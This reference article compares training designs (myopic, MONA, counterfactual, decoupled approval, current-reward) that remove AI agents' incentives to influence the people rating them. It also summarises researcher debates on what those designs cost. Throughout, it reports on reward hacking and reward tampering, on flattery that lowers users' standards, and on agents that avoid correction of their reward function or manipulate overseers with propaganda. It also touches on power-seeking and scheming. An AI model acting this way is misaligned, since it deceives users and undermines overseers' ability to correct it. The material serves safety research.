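# What it costs to train AI without incentives to influence people: myopic, counterfactual, decoupled and current-reward agents against ordinary reinforcement learning

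## The four designs and how their cost is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, some process scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers train chatbots and some recommender systems this way, using scores that come from people's clicks, ratings or choices between two answers. But people change in response to what a system shows them, so an agent can raise its score either by doing its job better or by changing the person who judges its work.

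Researchers have proposed four families of training objectives that remove an AI's reward for changing the person who judges it: myopic, counterfactual, decoupled and current-reward. Each requires the developer to give up something, such as long-range planning, some good effects on users, or money for extra feedback. Researchers disagree about whether these losses are tolerable, partly because they disagree about what counts as a loss.

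### Ordinary reinforcement learning and the influence incentive

At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and takes an action a. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a). An episode is a full run from the first step to the last.

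Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count towards the return. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. If γ is 1, it adds the full 10, and if γ is 0, it adds nothing. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts.

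An early action may be valuable because of a reward that arrives much later, so the algorithm needs a way to pass credit back to it, a problem called credit assignment. Policy gradients, one common family of algorithms, raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to the whole return that followed it. Other algorithms learn to estimate the value of each state, which is the return to expect from there on, and credit an action with the value of the state it leads to. Neither calculation includes a term for how the later reward came about.

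*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an automated personal assistant. To make it useful, its designers have it regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and train it to maximise expected satisfaction. Suppose some of its behaviour happens to make the user easier to please, for example by making them readier to give high ratings or fonder of things that follow simple rules. Ratings then rise on every later task, and credit assignment attributes the increase to the behaviour that changed the user. The designers did not ask for this, and the assistant need not understand or intend it.

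Recommender systems offer the same opportunity. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. A system that maximises engagement over a long period gains by moving people towards those tastes.

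Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy case that shows how long the horizon must be for influence to raise total reward. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one a system shows him at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. By Bob's own ratings, the system breaks even after two steps and gains 100 with each further step. They also prove a general version for a simple class of problems, in which a person can switch once, irreversibly, between two sets of preferences. If the average rating available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough, because any loss from switching happens once while the gain continues.

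An influence incentive is a gain in the training objective from changing a person's preferences, or the feedback itself, rather than from doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a causal condition for it: the agent must be able to cause some event, and the event must raise the reward it observes. In a causal diagram, this is a path from the action, through the person or the feedback mechanism, to the reward. A weak agent may have the incentive but never find a strategy that exploits it. The four designs still target the incentive itself, so that safety does not depend on the agent staying weak.

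### Four objectives that remove it

Myopic optimisation sets the discount factor γ to zero. The agent takes the action that maximises the immediate reward r(s, a) and gets no credit for rewards at later steps. This rules out long plans of every kind, including plans to influence people.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to put the useful plans back. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, keep the one-step optimisation and add a second term:

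choose the action a that maximises r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person, a model or a combination of both. Approval estimates how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than the optimiser's search through consequences. The overseer must give A without seeing what the action led to, because approval that depends on outcomes would again reward the agent for the later effects of its actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove in the MONA paper that such an agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, but training no longer rewards multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns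 a high return through several steps, none of which suffices alone. In three test environments, ordinary RL learned such strategies and MONA did not.

A one-step objective counts the engagement that clickbait brings now but not the user trust it erodes later. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence whose rewards arrive late, but also hides the long-term harm of influence that works immediately. Myopia is a partial remedy, and the MONA paper does not claim more for it. A designer can also choose a middle setting that counts rewards for the next M steps and uses approval for later effects.

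Decoupled approval addresses a narrower problem. Feedback on an action normally arrives after the action, which may already have corrupted it. Uesato and colleagues instead draw two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one, ask for approval of the other (the query), and train only on that approval. The action being judged is then never systematically the one that tampered with the feedback. The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the rating of every possible query by the same amount, which they say is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Like MONA, their version optimises one step at a time and relies on approval to account for the long run.

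Counterfactual objectives change the world in which the score applies. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin by marking off what they call delicate state: a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Write U for the return and Z for the delicate state. Ordinary RL maximises U(a, Z as a changes it). The counterfactual rule is:

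choose the action a that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z as it would have been under a default action)

The real user may still change as a side effect, but the agent gets no reward for that change. Someone has to estimate the missing history of Z. The most principled method simulates how the person would have developed under a trusted default policy. A cruder one applies a rule of thumb for how such people usually change, and the crudest assumes the person stays as they are today. In the recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues define the natural preference shift as how a user's tastes would drift under a random recommender, and they penalise departures from it. They concede that this also penalises some harmless shifts. Farquhar and colleagues stress in the path-specific paper that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if accidental effects on the delicate state are unlikely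 to be bad.

Current-reward objectives change only how the agent scores the future states it predicts. Let θₜ be the reward function in force at step t. At step k, an ordinary RL agent adds up the future rewards R(sₜ; θₜ), scoring each state with the function in force at that state's time step. A current-reward agent adds up R(sₜ; θₖ), scoring every state with the function in force at step k, so it gains nothing directly by changing the later function.

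There are two versions, and they behave very differently. Everitt and colleagues illustrate them with a grid world in which the designers want diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects the mistake. An agent that plans on the fact that its own later actions will follow the later reward function has a reason to preserve the present one, so it keeps away from the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if the present function would govern all its later actions has no such reason. It lets the correction happen and gathers diamonds. (An ordinary RL agent in the same world rewrites its reward to pay for both, then collects both.)

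If the designers measure the reward function only once, they risk another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In the 2024 paper, they imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model records the preferences of a client, Charlie, at the start. If Charlie approves of unhealthy habits of thought at that point, the chatbot keeps encouraging them after he might have come to doubt them.

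In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval, counterfactual reward and current-reward optimisation as one operation, which replaces the delicate state with a value that the action under evaluation cannot affect. Decoupled approval takes that value from a separate draw of the same policy, counterfactual reward from a hypothetical safe policy, and current-reward optimisation from the present. A design's cost depends a good deal on where the value comes from and on how much of the person's state the designer treats as delicate.

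### One example through all four

To illustrate the differences, suppose an assistant works with a user on a weekly report over two periods, now and later, with no discounting. It can help by writing a decent report each week. It can teach, which makes this week's report weaker but improves their joint work later. Or it can lower the user's standards by turning in passable work with enough flattery that the user comes to think careless work is excellent.

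| Action | Value now | Value later, as the user will then rate it | Value later, by today's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Teach | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Lower the user's standards | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The first two columns of numbers add up to 12, 13 and 15 for the three options, so ordinary RL chooses to lower the user's standards, which gives the highest return, 15. By the user's current standards, that choice is worth 5 + 3 = 8, the lowest value of the three.

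An agent with only myopia compares the first-period rewards of 6, 4 and 5 and picks help, which is worth 12 over both periods. It avoids the bad influence but also misses the lesson, because the payoff from each comes later.

With MONA, an overseer who accurately foresees the later value of each action, judged by today's standards, gives approval of 6 to helping, 9 to teaching and 3 to lowering standards. The totals are 12, 13 and 8, so the agent teaches. This result depends on the quality of the overseer's approval. If the overseer expects only 7 from teaching, its total drops to 11 and the agent helps instead. If flattery misleads the overseer into expecting 9 from lowered standards, that total rises to 14 and the agent lowers standards.

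Suppose decoupled approval starts from the same totals of 12, 13 and 8, but flattery also inflates the rating in progress by 6. An agent that receives ratings only for what it has just done would score the flattering action at 8 + 6 = 14 and learn to flatter. Under decoupling, the extra 6 is added to whichever action the user happens to be rating. If the assistant flatters a third of the time, every action's rating rises by 2 points on average, the totals become 14, 15 and 10, and teaching still comes first. But the user must often rate something that did not happen, such as a lesson never given. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder for people than rating what they saw, because they have to imagine what the action would have led to.

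A current-reward agent predicts what happens in both periods and scores it by today's standards, so it also gets scores of 12, 13 and 8 and chooses to teach. It needs a good prediction of what teaching will achieve and a faithful record of what the user values now, but it doesn't need approval for each action.

The counterfactual agent does worse here if its designers freeze the whole user. Teaching adds value by making the user more skilled, but a frozen user acquires no skill, so the later value of teaching falls from 9 to 6 and its total to 10. Lowering the user's standards scores 8 and helping scores 12, so the agent helps. If the designers had frozen only the user's standards and let skill change, teaching would still have scored 13. Treating skill as delicate therefore loses the user one point of value, though the decision may have been reasonable, since nobody can always tell in advance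 which changes in a person are improvements.

| Objective | Totals it compares (help, teach, lower) | Choice | Observed return | Worth by today's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 12, 13, 15 | Lower standards | 15 | 8 |
| Bare myopia | 6, 4, 5 | Help | 12 | 12 |
| MONA, accurate foresight | 12, 13, 8 | Teach | 13 | 13 |
| Decoupled approval, no tampering | 12, 13, 8 | Teach | 13 | 13 |
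| Counterfactual, user frozen | 12, 10, 8 | Help | 12 | 12 |
| Current-reward | 12, 13, 8 | Teach | 13 | 13 |

To make the rows comparable, the observed-return column gives the return that ordinary RL would record for the chosen action, which is its value now plus its later value as the user will rate it at that time.

### What counts as a cost

Observed return is the total reward that the training process records. Intended performance is how well the agent does the task by the standard its designers intended. In the example, replacing ordinary RL with bare myopia lowers observed return by a fifth, from 15 to 12, but raises intended performance from 8 to 12.

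The gap between the two can be much larger. In the path-specific paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent on its way to an ice cream, with a person blocking the short path. Pushing the person into the river leads to a return of 10, and walking the long way round leads to 1. The counterfactual agent takes the long way, so its recorded return is nine tenths lower, even though it has done exactly what its designers hoped. They could have penalised the pushing directly in such a simple world, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write the penalty down.

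A measured gap between ordinary RL and a safer method therefore mixes different things, so this reference splits it into three parts. None of the papers above makes this split.

Gains from influence are the extra reward that an ordinary RL agent gets by changing the judge. In the example, lowering standards scores 15 points and teaching, the best option without that influence, scores 13, so the gain is 2 points. All the safer designs give up this gain, as intended.

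Legitimate long-term gains are what an agent gains by planning ahead in ways the user would welcome. Here the gain is 1 point, because teaching scores 13 and helping scores 12. A purely myopic agent loses this point, as does a counterfactual agent that holds the whole user fixed. A MONA agent keeps it if the overseer sees the value of teaching and loses it otherwise.

The return does not reflect the expense of extra feedback, which covers the overseer's hours, the ratings of actions not taken, and the models needed to predict or simulate a user. Human feedback is expensive, and Uesato and colleagues list the large amount of data their agents needed among the limitations of their experiments.

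Bare myopia has a gap of 3, of which 2 is forgone influence and 1 is a real loss to the user. MONA with good foresight has a gap of 2, all of it forgone influence, plus the expense of the overseer. The size of each gap alone doesn't show how much of it is a real loss to the user.

The line between the first two kinds of gain, however, depends on a judgement about which of a person's preferences should count, which the data alone can't settle. Carroll and colleagues open the 2024 paper with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and some time later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant helped talk her out of her worry about unhealthy food, her later satisfaction could be counted as a gain from influence or as a service to someone who changed her mind. They show that the same mathematical problem can describe an objectionable influence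 or a welcome one, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. Much of a tutor's or therapist's job, for instance, is to change the person. An experimenter can settle the matter in a toy world by writing down the true reward, but nobody has such a record for a deployed recommender, so estimates of the split will be rough at best.

The competitiveness cost of a safer method is the performance, money or time lost by using it in place of ordinary RL. Whether a developer can bear that loss depends on what rivals are doing. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three ways an AI system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can have it ready not much later than the others. Most contests involve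 all three, in different proportions.

The relative importance of performance, price and completion date depends on the scenario. If a sudden jump in capability hands control to whoever gets there first, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI systems come to dominate the economy over decades, the date hardly matters, and small differences in performance and price add up. In a long strategic struggle between a few powerful factions, the quality of an AI adviser's advice matters more than its price. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

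Lost long-term gains count as a performance cost under this scheme. Extra feedback costs money, and also time when the feedback is slow. The MONA paper says, for example, that an overseer might run a prediction market or commission a whole research project to decide how much to approve of an action. Forgone influence is harder to classify. It is no loss to the user, but a company that sells engagement counts the missing clicks as lost revenue, and a rival that keeps those clicks looks like the better performer on the measures both companies use.

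## The view that the cost is too high

It might be worth losing some revenue to have an agent that gains nothing by changing people. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training isn't worthwhile, because it makes agents much harder to train and has no clear safety benefit. He meant one-step training on an overseer's approval, which MONA later used. Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues, answered him at length. Both were discussing agents that act in the world over many steps. Ngo thought his argument was weaker for systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

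### Predicting results instead of observing them

Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. Under ordinary RL, an overseer who is unsure about the email can give a reward of 0, then reward or penalise the agent once the reply shows whether the email was a good one. Credit assignment links that later reward to the decision to send. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. They must also judge a speech from the draft, before any audience has reacted, and a business idea before anyone has built the business.

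The difficulty grows with the agent's ability. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was rewarded for winning, which a few lines of code can check. Training it on approval would have required its developers to understand the merits of each move before the program learned to play it, which Ngo estimated would have delayed the project by years or decades. An overseer who rewards outcomes only has to recognise a good one, but an overseer who gives approval has to foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn to use, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

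Shah agreed in part. If people could write correct reward functions, asking for their approval instead would be a significant handicap, because they would have to predict consequences that the agent could have predicted for them. But under any method, either the overseer or the agent has to predict long-run effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. Leaving the prediction to the agent is safe only if it chooses actions according to what people consider good, and Shah knew of no reliable way to ensure that. The overseer therefore has to make the prediction, possibly with the agent's help.

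Ngo had already granted the point for plans that take years or decades. But he expected most training to happen in simulation, where running an episode to its end takes few resources. He also thought important consequences often appear within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to backtrack. Once an agent had been working for a month, its developers could also reward it for things it had done a month earlier. Together, the two positions suggest that approval is at the greatest disadvantage on tasks whose results arrive soon enough to train on but are too hard to foresee. The disadvantage is smaller when an action's merit is immediately clear, and also for plans lasting decades, because every method then needs a forecast.

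Shah responded to the Go example by proposing to make the overseer stronger than the agent through amplification or debate, which use AI systems to help a person judge. The agent could then still surprise people with a new strategy, provided the assisted overseer would have found it given time. If developers want an agent that surpasses even this overseer, they must hope that it generalises well from the feedback it got, and Shah did not expect myopic training to do much better there than ordinary RL, if it did better at all. This is a large concession, because outcome rewards in Go produced an agent that surpassed its teachers.

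### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's second objection was that a myopic agent's safety comes from the overseer's good judgement, and that a developer could put the same judgement into an ordinary reward. He supported this with a short derivation.

The optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the highest expected return an agent can get from state s if it begins with action a. Write s′ for the next state and a′ for an action available there. When the outcome of each action is certain, the function satisfies

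Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Now let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval. Put M in place of Q and solve for the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

An ordinary RL agent trained on this reward has M as its optimal Q-function, so in every state it prefers the action with the highest approval, as the myopic agent does.

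The assistant with the weekly report illustrates the conversion. Counting both weeks, an overseer with accurate foresight gives helping a score of 12, teaching 13 and lowering the user's standards 8. After each of these first-week actions, the best action available in the second week is worth 6, 9 or 3 respectively by today's standards. With γ at 1, subtracting these values from the scores gives first-week rewards of 12 − 6 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 and 8 − 3 = 5. The second-week rewards are then 6, 9 and 3, so the totals are 12, 13 and 8, and ordinary RL chooses teaching. The long horizon does no harm here because the second week's reward doesn't rise when the user's standards fall.

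Ngo admitted that the converted reward can be hard to calculate. For instance, if an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, nobody can check them all to find the maximum. He still expected that anyone able to estimate an action's full future value could write down a very close approximation to the converted reward.

Shah accepted the algebra but questioned the purpose of the conversion. With approval feedback, the credit assignment problem is already solved, because the agent immediately receives a score of 13 for teaching. After the conversion, the agent receives a reward of 4 for teaching and must discover the other 9 for itself. With fixed approval scores, developers could also use supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers and avoids the shifting value estimates of RL. Ngo agreed that after a plain conversion the myopic version would learn better.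 He thought a long horizon becomes useful when the overseer sees later results, notices that an earlier judgement was wrong, and issues extra rewards to correct it.

Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the conversion fails if the reward can depend only on states or outcomes and not on actions. He also thought it proved too little, because every policy is optimal for some reward function, even a policy that acts at random. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how dangerous a policy is from knowing that an equivalent reward exists. It is more useful to compare the rewards and the approvals that people would actually give, including their mistakes.

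Shah based most of his defence on those mistakes. He argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best available plan, while a small error in approval probably won't. Simple rewards tend to favour convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. His example was a boat-racing agent whose faulty reward led it to learn to go round in circles, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of. He conceded that a person handing out rewards would have stopped it too, so the case may only show that people judge better than a crude scoring rule.

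Ngo replied with the example of an agent that is rewarded for each berry it collects. This agent has reason to gain power, because power helps it collect more berries. If an overseer instead approves of actions to the extent that they should lead to more berries, and predicts this correctly, the agent still learns to gain power. Shah said that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who can see this can also penalise it with an ordinary reward.

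Abram Demski suggested that the kind of error matters. If the overseer's errors on different questions are independent, they should do little damage, but a single wrong belief about what people value skews many judgements in the same direction. Shah's claim seems sound for independent errors. But an overseer who consistently mistakes flattery for good service will train an agent to flatter about as reliably with approval as with reward.

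### Semi-myopia and the manipulated overseer

The conversion assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training, and Ngo acknowledged that the two methods give different results when it can. If an agent can raise its feedback at certain steps, ordinary RL teaches it to seek out those steps, while myopic training teaches it only to exploit them when they occur. Ngo gave this little weight, because an agent is unlikely to find its training code by random exploration, and one that went looking for it would already have the intentions that developers want to prevent. He took the manipulation of people more seriously, because an agent can start with slight manipulation and get a small reward for it.

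The main issue in the exchange about manipulation was when the overseer gives the rating. Shah observed that most deep RL algorithms don't use their rewards until an episode ends, so an overseer could watch the whole episode before rating each action. Ngo called this semi-myopia. Each action is still trained only on its own rating, but the rating reflects what happened afterwards. In the email example, the overseer reads the reply before rating the decision to send the email, which recovers most of the lost information.

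If the overseer rates each action after seeing the whole episode, the incentive to influence the overseer returns. Suppose an agent's first ten actions gradually persuade the overseer that the eleventh state is wonderful. Looking back, the overseer rates all ten highly, and training reinforces them. Ordinary RL would have had the same result by passing credit back from a high reward at the end. Under semi-myopia, the deceived overseer assigns that credit instead. Ngo concluded that nobody can defend myopic training as effective because it uses whole-episode ratings and also as safe because it prevents manipulation. MONA requires the overseer to approve actions before their results are known, which keeps the safety but gives up the information in those results.

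Shah suggested evaluating each episode before the agent has taken enough actions to manipulate anyone. Ngo thought that even this would fail with a competent overseer, and gave the example of an agent trained to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A good enough prediction includes the propaganda, which sways the overseer into rating the opening a little higher, so the agent is rewarded for its plan to manipulate before it has written any later paragraphs.

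An overseer who predicts only roughly would escape the propaganda. But Ngo argued that they also could not train the agent to build a rocket, because that requires approving particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them. Evaluation too coarse to reproduce the manipulation would also be too coarse to produce a competitive agent. He allowed that manipulative plans could depend on finer detail than useful ones, but thought this unlikely, since engineering generally needs more precision than persuasion.

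This is the most important and least secure step in his case. It holds only if an overseer must picture the finished rocket in detail to approve of a bolt. Engineers commonly accept a part because it meets a specification, and an overseer might use a similar rule to reject a slanted paragraph without foreseeing its effect on readers. We can't tell from the derivation how widely such rules would work, because that depends on the people and tasks involved.

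By the end, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that this was where they differed. Shah thought people can give approval without estimating how good the consequences will be. He said they mostly act on habits and learned rules of thumb. For example, people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and they do so without first predicting the outcomes. If the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, such judgements could be enough to train the agent. Ngo thought people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that an overseer judging an agent capable of new strategies would end up predicting and evaluating the results. He had also been assuming a more intelligent overseer, and he said that settling the question would require a better understanding of what happens during amplification. In the meantime, he preferred to add some myopic supervision to a largely non-myopic process.

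They agreed that myopic training probably doesn't make an agent think myopically, because an agent that has to earn approval for its long-run usefulness does well by reasoning about the long run. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith similarly warns that short episodes designed to instil long-term optimisation can, like long ones, make a model more likely to form goals that extend beyond the episode. If so, some of the effort that approval requires goes into producing foresight that carries its own risk.

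### Can a powerful objective be myopic at all?

A more sweeping objection came up a year later. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), proposed building agents that care only about their next action, not its long-term consequences. He hoped they could do everything people want from advanced AI without ever having a reason to deceive. His main example was an agent that tries to produce the same output as HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies in turn.

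Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI safety, objected that the far-sightedness lies in the work to be done. If an AI designs a microscopic machine that must function for days, then something in the process has reasoned about days, whatever its parts look like from inside. John Wentworth restated this as a claim about problems: some problems inherently require long time horizons, and a myopic solver cannot solve them. Hubinger accepted that the important tasks are of this kind but denied that a myopic solver must fail at them. A commenter called dxu then asked whether any sufficiently powerful objective might be non-myopic, and pressed a dilemma. Either the agent fails to copy the far-sighted process well enough to do useful work, or it copies it fully and is no safer than the original. (Dxu was arguing from a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's views and did not necessarily endorse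 them.)

Hubinger answered that he was using "myopic" to describe the agent's goal. The agent may reason about consequences any distance ahead, by search, deduction or any other means, as long as it reasons in order to produce a particular action and not a particular state of the world. A perfect copy of a deceptive process would also deceive, so developers should choose a process that would not. They can't run that process directly, because the candidates that seem both safe and capable, such as HCH, are far too slow.

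Dxu replied that this assumes a process that is both powerful and honest. On this view, planning towards goals finds deceptive strategies along with useful ones, and no simple filter separates them. Hubinger himself thought that HCH was probably not capable enough and that developers would need a stronger target. Ngo asked why an agent trained to imitate HCH wouldn't just learn HCH's long-term goals, which seemed to him a more natural thing to learn. Hubinger agreed that imitation training alone would probably go wrong, and said that his plan also needed tools that did not yet exist for checking what kind of goal a model has.

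The sweeping claim is too strong as a statement about training objectives. An agent with a discount factor of zero can choose the best long-term action if its overseer supplies the foresight, as the assistant did when it chose to teach. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that this only moves the foresight elsewhere, and that whatever supplies it would be either dangerous or not capable enough. That version of the objection is close to Ngo's about prediction, but adds the worry that a capable enough overseer may itself be unsafe.

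### Markets and agents

Safer designs also have to compete with less careful ones. The best-known argument that they will lose is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, online since at least 2017 and revised several times. Branwen uses "tool AI" for a system that only supplies information, such as a classification or a suggested route, for a person to act on, and "agent AI" for one that acts by itself. He expects agents to win because they are worth more to their owners and end up more intelligent.

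The economic half of the argument starts with the delay that human oversight adds. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. As the machine improves, the person becomes the bottleneck and later a source of errors. In chess matches where humans teamed up with programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human blunders increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Customers also want results. Drivers, for example, would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist unless they are considerably worse.

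Developers have since moved the way he expected. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) said that training on outcomes seemed more powerful but did not treat it as sure to dominate. It noted that long episodes were then unwieldy and that the most capable models had had little such training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

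None of this counts directly against a myopic agent, which can act without asking anyone once its training is over. The delay comes during training instead, when each hour an overseer spends on approval holds up the product and adds to its price. In the discussion of his proposal, Hubinger argued that when companies want good results, part of what they want is a model that does what its users intend. Quintin Pope answered that over a wide range of abilities, extra capability brings a higher return than extra alignment. He didn't know how large a penalty a myopic objective carries, but he thought even a fairly small one might make it implausible that most developers would adopt such an objective voluntarily.

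The other half of Branwen's argument is closer to Ngo's. An agent can choose which data to learn from and can test its own best guesses, so it learns things that no fixed set of examples contains. He offers a quick proof that an agent never does worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and simply behave as one. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and a horizon long enough to benefit from its exploring. Branwen admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. He lists Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* as a case for the opposite forecast, that narrow tools will win economically.

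Branwen's most striking evidence is again AlphaGo. It reached professional level when trained to predict the moves in human games, but it surpassed every human only after playing against itself. Learning from outcomes brought a large gain, but the rules of Go decide who wins, so the program had no human judge to influence and its developers had no such incentive to remove. Branwen also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm. There the reward comes from people whom the system can change, so a higher score could include gains from influence as well as from better recommendations.

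## The view that little of value is lost

The case for learning from outcomes is weaker for most of the work people want from AI than it is for Go, because no rules settle whether that work succeeded. There are three arguments that developers could give up long-horizon training and lose little. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an overseer with AI help can judge actions well enough to train an agent that outperforms people. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, argued that long-range planning gains little in an unpredictable world. Eric Drexler argued that useful work divides into bounded services, which don't need long-range goals.

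### Approval in place of outcomes

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly their overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe this idea as similar to their own. Christiano expected approval to keep most of the benefits of an agent that pursues goals, but he acknowledged that the agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and the overseer. An approval-directed chess program, for example, makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. He also conceded that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of.

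The limit depends on how well the overseer judges, and people can often judge better than they act. Farquhar and colleagues use this in an appendix that compares MONA with imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. Let V(s) be the return that the expert would go on to earn from state s. The overseer approves of an action according to the state s′ it leads to, as if the expert took over from there:

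A(s, a) = expected value of V(s′)

The MONA agent then chooses the action with the highest r(s, a) + A(s, a). The expert's own action is one of the options, so the agent's choice must have at least as high a value. The policy improvement theorem extends this from single decisions to whole episodes, so the agent's expected return from every state is at least as high as the expert's. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. Farquhar and colleagues call imitation a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA a "1-step" improvement.

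The gain can add up. Suppose that at each of ten steps an expert takes an action worth 1, although an action worth 2 is available and has no effect on later steps. An imitator earns 10. At the first step, the MONA agent compares 2 + 9 with 1 + 9 and takes the better action. It does the same at every later step and earns 20.

But one step of improvement can't produce a plan that needs two unusual moves. Suppose a job has two steps and ordinary moves earn 1 each. A sacrifice earns 0 but allows a follow-up worth 5. The expert would miss the follow-up and play an ordinary move, so the sacrifice scores 0 + 1 = 1, against 1 + 1 = 2 for an ordinary move, and the agent never tries it. Ordinary RL could discover the follow-up by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder, as the kind of move that would be difficult or impossible to learn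 with MONA. Their theorem also assumes perfect training and an overseer who knows exactly what the expert would earn from every state.

A developer could repeat the improvement with the trained agent as the new expert. The overseer would then need to know what this agent earns from each state, and if the developer measured that from results, the agent would again be learning from outcomes. The developer could instead improve the overseer's judgement. In the example, an overseer who noticed the follow-up would give the sacrifice an approval of 5, and the agent would learn to make it.

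### One round of amplification

Christiano's solution was to let the overseer consult the agent. This is the kind of help that Shah relied on in his answer to Ngo. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned it into a training method called iterated amplification. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An unaided person may judge the designs badly, and it would take about ten years to see how each one worked out. One round of training goes as follows:

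1. A person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs more, which serves passengers better and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the current agent answer these questions. They can work one after another, so the person can use each answer in choosing the next question.
3. The person weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. This requires value judgements, for example about how much risk to accept in return for a lower cost.
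4. A second model learns from records of this process to imitate the person's part. It then takes the person's place and, with the agent's help, answers many more questions than the person has time for.
5. The agent trains on these questions and verdicts until it can give a verdict directly, without breaking the question up.

At first the agent's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can do alone. In later rounds its copies help more, so the person and copies together can answer slightly harder questions, and the agent learns to answer those too. If the question is how useful a proposed action would be, the answer can serve as approval in MONA.

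Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, while the agent trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of those answers. This is encouraging because human time is likely to be the most expensive part of amplification. But every toy problem came with a known way to divide it, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide real problems.

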